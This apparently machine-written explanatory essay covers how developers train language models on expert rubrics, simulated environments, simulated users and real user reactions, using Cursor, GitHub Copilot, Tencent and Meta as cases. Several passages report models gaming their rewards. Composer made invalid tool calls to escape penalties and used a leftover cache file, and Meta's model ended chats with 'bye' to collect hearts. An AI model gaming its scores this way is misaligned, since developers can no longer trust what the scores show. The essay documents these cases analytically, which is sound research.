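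An AI judge can be useful even when it could not write a good answer itself, because checking is often easier than writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. A rubric makes checking easier still by splitting the judgment into small questions. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped small judge models most.

Experts are still needed. When a model wrote the rubrics without seeing reference answers, the score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%. Using one generic rubric for every prompt also did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 people still wrote most of the rubrics that laboratories bought. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) extends the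 approach to agents, with specialists guiding the rubrics. Developers can also have a judge apply general written principles to every answer, which is cheaper but less specific.

Rubrics can also improve training where a program already checks the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone. Other rubrics penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning.

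Rubrics suit tasks where experts broadly agree on what a good answer contains and can write it down in advance. They are worse at catching mistakes that nobody expected. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the model that wrote those criteria could not predict which mistakes mattered, since doing so often takes human experience. Users help find such unexpected mistakes. A model can also learn the judge's biases, which is another form of reward hacking, so careful researchers train with one set of judges and test with another.

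### Practice environments

Much professional work consists of a series of actions, so grading a single answer isn't enough. Developers therefore use environments, which combine software a model can act in, tasks to do there, and a way to score the result. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The model reads the page, clicks and types as a customer would, and a program compares its final answer with the right one. In a copy of Excel, the task might be to turn a table of raw sales data into a summary by region. When there is no single right result, an AI judge can grade the work against a rubric.

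Developers can build coding environments largely automatically. SWE-rebench, a project that Kourabi and Patel describe, started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each piece of software, and a program ran the software's tests before and after the human programmer's fix. SWE-rebench kept a task only if the fix made a failing test pass without breaking anything else. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes.

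Other fields need more manual work. Engineers build the software, while doctors, lawyers or accountants design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to score answers. These experts' contracts typically last at least three months. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly priced a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. These prices give a rough idea of the labour involved. At $120 an hour, $2,000 pays for about 17 hours of an engineer's time and $300,000 pays for 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Several people can share that work, and many website copies come from cheaper developers overseas.

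Part of the time goes into stopping models from cheating. For instance, a model given a coding task may look up the fix in later versions of the project. One founder told Barber and Denain that preventing this takes many rounds of testing. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one said that a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

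In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. According to a Forbes report relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies on environments and other kinds of data.

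Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for each task. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, one training run spends $480 on that task and five runs spend $2,400. A badly designed task could waste all of that. Mechanize sells expensive environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the estimate holds if its assumptions about the length of attempts and the reuse of tasks are right.

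Money may not be the main limit. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, including environments that train models to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads). Good tasks of this kind require experts in attacking AI systems, and he says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are only so many to hire. He warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop." A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed disagreed about the cause, saying that experts are not that hard to find but managing them and checking their work is. Both could be right, since the supply of experts varies by field, and there are far more accountants than top security testers. In either case, the delay comes from the need for skilled labour, and releasing the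 model to the public wouldn't remove it.

Environments suit long tasks whose results somebody can check. Developers can also buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

An environment is only as good as its grader. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested a widely used grader in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that people reported in open-source projects, and tests that decide whether a model has fixed them. METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of these projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

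The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 problems, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would receive an adjusted score of 50%.

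Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic grader, but this fell to about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. METR considers such estimates rough because most of the tasks were short.

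METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on what models can do. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would have a chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, dates from 2025, and today's models may do much better.

The study is strong evidence that code can pass tests and still be unacceptable, but it does not show that AI developers need users to fix this. METR paid the maintainers by the hour to review changes that nobody was going to use, so the maintainers were acting as expert labellers. An AI developer could also hire experts and train a model on their verdicts, or turn their complaints into a rubric. Learning the conventions of every company that might use the model would be harder, because most of their code is private.

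Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a code change to check that particular solution, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. It has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and a check of 138 problems found serious faults in 59.4%, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). METR found that tests rejected good work less often. Its maintainers accepted a change that the tests had rejected for only one of 27 problems, though METR had not chosen the 27 at random.

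### Simulated users

A conversation is harder to practise than a coding task because what happens next depends on the other person. Developers therefore give a second model a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and have it write the user's messages while the model in training replies. A program or an AI judge then scores the whole conversation. Developers simulate users because testing with live people is slow, very expensive and hard to scale, according to Google Research's *ConvApparel*. They can also rerun a simulated user under the same conditions, which makes it useful for comparing versions of a model.

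*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how realistic these simulators are on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, and then 31 simulators played the customer in the same tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

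The simulated customers were too easy to help. As a customer, GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people, and was polite in 49%, compared with 15% for people. A person might write that they need help with a return under the name Sarah, while a simulator is likely to give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. A simulator is also less likely to complain when the agent makes a mistake. More capable models were not consistently more realistic, and instructions to behave more like a person made one simulator less realistic overall.

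Simulators were also unreliable judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic score also differed from people's judgments. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Participants may have been wrong in some cases, since a customer can't see whether the shop's database is correct, but neither score can simply replace the other.

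Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the simulator could raise an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also compared simulated users with people on 18 of the shopping tasks. The agent succeeded with only 39.0% of American participants on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, but with 30.8% on tasks where it had always failed in simulation. The researchers had sorted the tasks using only five runs each, so chance may explain part of the difference. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulator predicted its results less accurately for the first group, so a developer who relied on simulation could easily miss the gap.

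The people in both studies were paid and followed a script, so real customers might differ from simulators in other ways too. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) instead used records of 31,865 real online shopping sessions. Models given only written instructions correctly predicted 11.86% of shoppers' actions. A small model trained on real sessions predicted 17.26%, which is still low. Some errors are probably unavoidable, because even someone who knew a shopper well could not predict every click.

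These differences would matter less if training with an unrealistic simulated user still produced a good assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the user simulator they were trained with. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The same AI judges supplied the rewards for both.

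The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants. The one that had practised with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance, even though its rewards had risen during training. The one that had practised with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1%. In a separate automatic test, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing, by 12.9 percentage points, and did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real messages.

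This is some of the best evidence that users contribute something that substitutes for them lack, but it comes from a small assistant, and simpler changes recovered part of the gain. In the automatic test, an assistant that practised with a role-player given a real opening message and a personality beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for an assistant that practised with the simulator trained on real messages. People wrote those messages to other models between April 2023 and May 2024, so the assistant benefited from information about how people behave in conversation without anyone having to try it first.

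### Where experts are enough

Developers can train an open-ended skill without users if somebody else can recognise good work by reading it. This covers much of medicine, law, finance and software design, where an expert can write a rubric or review a sample, though users may still make the training cheaper or broader. Working out what a particular person wants, such as how to edit a text to their taste, is harder to train this way. Experts can judge the finished conversation, but training also requires realistic conversation partners, and the best simulated ones so far have learned from real users' messages.

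Experts also have to guess what people will ask. InstructGPT's customers wanted far more open-ended writing than the public research datasets contained, and tasks written by experts could be similarly unrepresentative. One researcher told Barber and Denain that task designers need product sense: "You want to know how people are actually using these tools." Kourabi and Patel think Google has an advantage here because it can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets.

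AI companies pay for this knowledge when they lack it. In China, they offer 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of how someone used an AI application and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work, according to Huxiu. At those prices, 10,000 usage records would cost at least 10 million yuan. The prices show that developers expect data on real behaviour to be useful, but they don't measure how much it improves a model. Buyers have become more careful, testing whether the data helps and blacklisting suppliers whose records are messy.

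Replacing users also removes information about what happens after the answer. A physician's rubric can check that a model told someone to see a doctor, but not whether they went. A lawyer can say that a contract looks sound, but its weak point may only appear in a dispute years later. An environment can include such consequences only if its builders already know them. For example, a copy of Airbnb can confirm that the model booked the cheapest flat, but not that the guest was happy there.

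## Training coding tools on what users accept, edit and keep

A coding tool can record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion or keeps typing, and can later log how much of the accepted code is still there. Its developers can turn these reactions into scores and train on them, which is the most direct way to use feedback from real users in training.

The developer serves a version of the model to users, records what they do with its output, turns their reactions into scores and uses those scores to update the model. After checking that the new version hasn't become worse at anything important, the developer serves it to users and repeats the process. This is also reinforcement learning, but the scores come from how people use the model's output at work instead of from unit tests.

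Much of the public evidence comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and has since renamed the product Grok Build, according to Ehsan (2026). All the training described here predates the new name.

### When to show a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. The model makes a prediction whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and if the editor shows it, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

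Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Tab has to be selective as well as accurate. Sometimes even a perfect model could not tell from the code what the programmer will do next, and it should not guess. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter to decide when to show a suggestion. Parth Thakkar examined the filter in 2022 and found that it calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

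Cursor wanted the model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, its expected score is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing it. One with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Training for a higher average score therefore teaches the model to make suggestions only above the 25% threshold, although nobody asks it to estimate the probability.

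For any other threshold *t*, the developer sets the scores at 1 − *t* and −*t*, which makes the expected score *p* − *t*. A 15% threshold like Copilot's would need scores of +0.85 and −0.15. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient method, which estimates how a small change to the model's parameters would affect its average score. In standard notation, the formula is

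$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(s, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action (making a suggestion or doing nothing), *R* is the score, and π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action *a* in state *s*. Training adjusts the parameters to make accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

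The average covers the current model's own suggestions, so the method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. Suppose an update makes the model start proposing to delete unused functions. The logs from the previous version contain no reactions to such proposals, so they can't show whether users want them. A unit test can score a new version's attempts immediately, but Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can collect their reactions.

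Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, that is about 25 to 33 million requests per cycle, though many of them would not have led to a visible suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but rejected fewer. For example, if the old model had shown 100 suggestions and users had accepted 25, the new one would have shown 79 and users would still have accepted about 25, so rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54.

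That helps anyone trying to concentrate, but the improvement seems to be mostly better timing. Some of the suggestions may also have become better, since the model could have dropped a few that users would have accepted and shown others instead. The two published percentages aren't enough to separate these effects.

### The loop for a coding agent

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. A user describes what they want, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor's March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company extended Tab's method to this model.

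Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor's systems condense the responses into scores. After updating the model's parameters, the team tests the new version for unexpected declines, using its own benchmark, CursorBench, among other tests. If there are no significant losses, the team releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day and keep the data on-policy or nearly so.

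Judging an agent's work is harder than recording whether a user pressed Tab to accept a suggestion. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses when it tests changes to the software around its models. The first is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's project after fixed periods. The second uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether they were satisfied. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to the next feature, and probably didn't if they paste in an error report.

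These measures can also show that an improvement isn't worth paying for. In one A/B test, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations and dropped it because it made almost no difference to the quality of the agent's work.

Cursor used similar measures to test real-time RL on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish starting rates or margins of error. The figures are probably relative changes, so if 10% of follow-ups had expressed dissatisfaction before, about 9.7% would have afterwards. The quality gains are therefore small, and the clearest gain is in speed.

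One reason may be that users' behaviour is a noisy signal. A programmer may delete good code because the plan has changed, or keep bad code because nobody has noticed the fault. Jackson and colleagues say the method needs large batches of data to make progress.

### Scores that taught the wrong thing

Tab scores zero when it shows nothing, which teaches it to avoid poor suggestions. With Composer, similar ways of avoiding a negative score became loopholes. Composer acts through tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a normal attempt risked a negative score, while an invalid call removed the example from training. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

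A subtler loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's score depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking more questions never put it at a disadvantage. The share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. The team noticed this while monitoring the editing rate and changed the reward.

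Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores their reactions. They also think it is harder to get away with, since people trying to finish their work will object, and each exploit serves as a bug report. They acknowledge that this depends on the score reflecting those objections. With the clarifying questions, the score kept rewarding the behaviour until staff intervened.

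Even an accurate record of acceptances can be a poor target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Developers had told GitHub that the measure didn't reflect what they needed.

Acceptance rate can favour a model that contributes less code. If users accept six of ten 5-character suggestions from one model and three of ten 40-character suggestions from another, the first has twice the acceptance rate but contributes only 30 characters, compared with 120 from the second. Users may also accept code and delete it a minute later. GitHub therefore began to optimise for the number of characters that users accept and keep, along with other measures. Its new model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

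Rewarding longer suggestions also led an early version trained with reinforcement learning to fill its completions with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them. Before releasing a model, GitHub now runs the model's code against tests, has an AI judge score the code, and asks its own developers and language specialists to compare models in their work. It then runs an A/B test with users and releases the model only if the improvement is statistically significant. This lets GitHub use feedback from users to choose between finished models without relying on it alone to guide training.

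### Training on the code users leave behind

A programmer's decision to accept or reject a suggestion shows whether it was welcome, but not what it should have been. A method from the Chinese company Tencent uses the programmer's finished code as the correct answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the method in CodeBuddy, a coding tool with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud.

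When the tool receives a request for a completion, it records the code before and after the cursor. Suppose one line begins `total =` and the next is `return total`. The model suggests `sum(prices)`, but the programmer wants to leave out refunds and writes `sum(p for p in prices if p > 0)` instead. The tool waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then treats whatever is between the two recorded pieces of code as the completion the model should have given.

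The gap often contains more code than a single suggestion should, because the programmer may have written several more lines before moving on. A second language model shortens the code to the next logical unit, such as one line or function call, so that a person could check it in seconds. Another check removes invalid code, passwords and examples whose answer doesn't fit the context. In some examples, the right answer is to suggest nothing. The team found that including one such example for every ten with code worked best, because a larger share made the model too reluctant to help. The team also reduced the number of very long completions and trivial ones, such as a closing bracket.

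The model then learns to reproduce the remaining answers through supervised fine-tuning, with the code before and after the gap as its prompt.

Over five months of improvements to this process, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The rate also rose among outside users, from 25.0% with the earlier model to 37.6% with the Echo-trained model.

The AI's share of users' code rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside. Inside the company, acceptance rose by 39% in relative terms, but the AI's share rose by only 9%. Much of the rise in acceptance may therefore have come from leaving out unwanted suggestions and making the rest easier to check, both of which Echo trains for directly. The increase in the AI's share suggests that the model also became somewhat more useful.

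Dong and colleagues stress the value of users' corrections, which reveal gaps in the model's knowledge. But each training example contains only the surrounding code and the final answer, not the model's original suggestion. If the programmer had written the same line without seeing a suggestion, the training example would have been identical. A company could therefore collect similar data by recording programmers in an ordinary editor, before it had a model to offer them.

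The experiment also needed only a small share of the data that users generated. CodeBuddy's users made an average of 273 requests each per day, or about 2.7 million in total, while the main training set contained 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests. The team spent the five months improving how it extracted, filtered and mixed the data, and did not need that long to collect enough user responses. More data would probably still have helped. In a separate test on Python code, the model's completions came closer to programmers' real code as the number of examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000, with no sign of levelling off.

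Copying users has a limit because they don't always write good code. Someone in a hurry may leave a temporary fix, and Echo could treat it as the right answer. Dong and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models improve, and want a system that judges the quality of users' code before training on it.

### Better timing or greater skill

Jackson and colleagues describe simulated environments as the main way to train coding models like Composer. A developer can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but the programmer is much harder to simulate, as the studies of simulated users also found. Training on live use avoids both that problem and the smaller errors in the simulated computer. Those errors can matter because models can sometimes detect a fake environment, as Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

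Composer 2, which Cursor released in the same month as its account of real-time RL, shows how much a model can gain from simulated work. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on a large collection of code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks in close copies of Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the product. The table shows Cursor's own measurements of the base model, the previous Composer and Composer 2.

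| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

The most useful comparison is between Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, because they are the same model before and after Cursor's training. Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher on CursorBench, but some of that gain comes from its training with Cursor's tools, which Kimi didn't have. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain almost disappears if we use the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for Kimi from its own test setup. The gain on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, is better evidence of greater skill. It was 14.4 points, or 10.9 if we use Moonshot's own figure.

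The 25-point gain can't be compared directly with the 2.28% rise in edits that users kept. If users already kept most edits, even a much more skilled model could raise the rate only slightly. But Cursor used CursorBench in the live loop to check for losses and did not report a gain on it, only improvements in speed and users' reactions. Together with the figures for Tab, this suggests that training on live reactions mainly improves timing and fit, although Cursor has not published a test that would rule out a gain in skill.

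Developers can also train some of these qualities without live users. Composer 2 had rewards for its coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. To make it work faster, Cursor subtracted a penalty for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1 - q)}$$

In this formula, *x* combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns the model uses, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. For example, with *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, and so do the 7 units between 8 and 15. The formula therefore penalizes extra work most on easy tasks, where users are most likely to notice a delay, and less on long ones. Cursor's staff had to choose the shape of the curve, and live users can help show whether they chose well, because a model that answers too hastily will produce more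 edits that people throw away.

The simulated training still drew on real use. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' own sessions. The median request is only 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined, but the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. In one task, the engineer briefly complains about an error message and points to some logs, and the model has to find the cause. Through these tasks, employees showed the company what its model needed to handle, without having to score every attempt the model made.

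### What Cursor's later models learned from

Cursor's next coding model, Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, relied even more on synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that it was trained on 25 times as many of them as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63 points on an independent index of coding agents, third behind Claude Opus 4.7 (67) and GPT-5.5 (65).

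Cursor also used a method that doesn't need users to correct the model's behaviour. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the developer inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the mistake. The hint changes the model's token probabilities, and training moves the model towards those probabilities even when the hint is absent. Cursor also applied this method to coding style and communication. Constructed tasks had loopholes too. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how a deleted function had been declared. Cursor discovered such tricks through automated monitoring, not user complaints.

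In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, describes two loops for improving its models. In the outer loop, the company uses ratings, comments, A/B test results and complaints from its own engineers to decide which weaknesses to work on. In the inner loop, it creates tests and difficult tasks for those weaknesses and trains the model on the tasks. Robinson says the opportunity for "massive speed-ups" is in the inner loop. On this account, users help Cursor decide what to improve, but the model does most of its practice without them.

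Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceXAI built together and released in July 2026, used Cursor's data on a much larger scale. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says its training included trillions of tokens recording how people and AI agents worked with code and software tools. The model could have become more skilled by learning from this data how programmers investigate a problem or recover from a mistake. Its reinforcement learning used difficult problems for which engineers specified the task and how to check a solution, and groups of AI agents then built the environments. Cursor has not reported how the model would have performed without the user data. CursorBench scores are not a reliable measure of the data's contribution, because Cursor accidentally included an earlier copy of its own code in the training.

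The two models that followed also improved through methods that don't depend on users' live reactions. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer period of training with selected model-generated data, examples that Grok 4.5 had rewritten, and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, with more problems that take many hours. Grok 4.6 scored 20.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks, and Grok 4.7 scored 38.0%.

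Live user reactions may be most valuable where a constructed task can't reflect what a particular group of users wants. In March 2026, Cursor was exploring ways to adapt Composer to individual organisations and kinds of work, whose coding habits differ from the average. These habits may include conventions like those METR's maintainers enforced. Cursor was also adapting its method to longer jobs, in which users respond less often but judge a complete result.

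## Training assistants on what users say they like

Most conversations with an assistant produce no code that the user can keep or delete. If someone asks for a poem or for advice about a quarrel with a friend, the developer learns what that person thought of the answer mainly from their next message or from which button they press.

### How often people react

Few users rate the replies they get. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, but only about 0.1% of replies get one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

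Users reveal more in their next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% retried the same request with some feedback, such as a correction or a missing detail, and 4.8% retried it without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were retries with feedback.

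Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, also examined WildChat and found less feedback. They counted 82% of follow-up messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. If we leave out opening messages, retries with feedback make up 36% of Jin and colleagues' count, about twice the share that Peng and colleagues counted as negative. The shares probably differ because users who add a detail aren't always complaining. Both teams found very little praise, presumably because satisfied users move on.

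### Turning hearts into a score

Han and colleagues wanted to train Meta's model on a clearly positive reaction that was linked to whether people kept using the chatbot, so they compared hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. When the share of replies that a user gave a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. These differences are small, since 8% higher odds would turn an even chance of staying into a 51.9% chance. They are also only correlations, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

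The team chose hearts and trained a reward model, which they call P[Love], to predict whether a reply would get one. They used a million training examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. At one heart per thousand replies, collecting that many takes about 100 million replies, so only a company with a very popular product could do this. The model scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't about 85% of the time.

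Hearts differ from the rankings that InstructGPT's labellers produced, because a user reacts to one answer without seeing alternatives. To test how much this matters, the team kept only one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the pairs.

P[Love] was good at predicting which versions of Meta's model would get more hearts. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts that each version had produced in live A/B tests. Meta can therefore reject a version before any user sees it if P[Love] predicts fewer hearts, so old feedback can partly replace new feedback. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to get hearts, and a score often becomes less accurate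 once a model is trained to raise it.

### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three also used two reward models trained on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

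| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rises in hearts are real but small in absolute terms. The baseline was about 1,000 hearts per million replies, and the two trained versions earned about 97 and 280 more. For the smaller gain, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts, so a million replies were barely enough to detect it.

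The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on pairs of answers, like InstructGPT's reward model, so we can read it the same way. If the 0.25-point gap between the first and last versions were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time. Compared with the middle version, they would prefer it about 52% of the time. Han and colleagues considered the middle version a healthy balance.

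The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with people staying, but the model learned to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly.

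Most of the remaining change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. The team concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for tone and style. Meta's annotators could have judged which of two replies was more cheerful, but they would have had to guess how much cheerfulness users wanted.

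### Learning from complaints

A written complaint contains more information than a heart because it can show what was wrong. In one of Jin and colleagues' methods, a model reads the user's follow-up and rewrites its earlier answer, for instance by adding the statistics the user asked for. The rewrite and the original then form a pair for direct preference optimization, a way of training on preferences without giving each answer a separate score. If *y*⁺ is the rewrite, *y*⁻ the original and *x* the conversation so far, training raises

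$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how sharply the training separates the two answers. Training makes the model more likely than the frozen copy to produce the rewrite and less likely to produce the original. Jin and colleagues also gave the model a short description of each user's tastes, which a language model had inferred from that user's earlier conversations.

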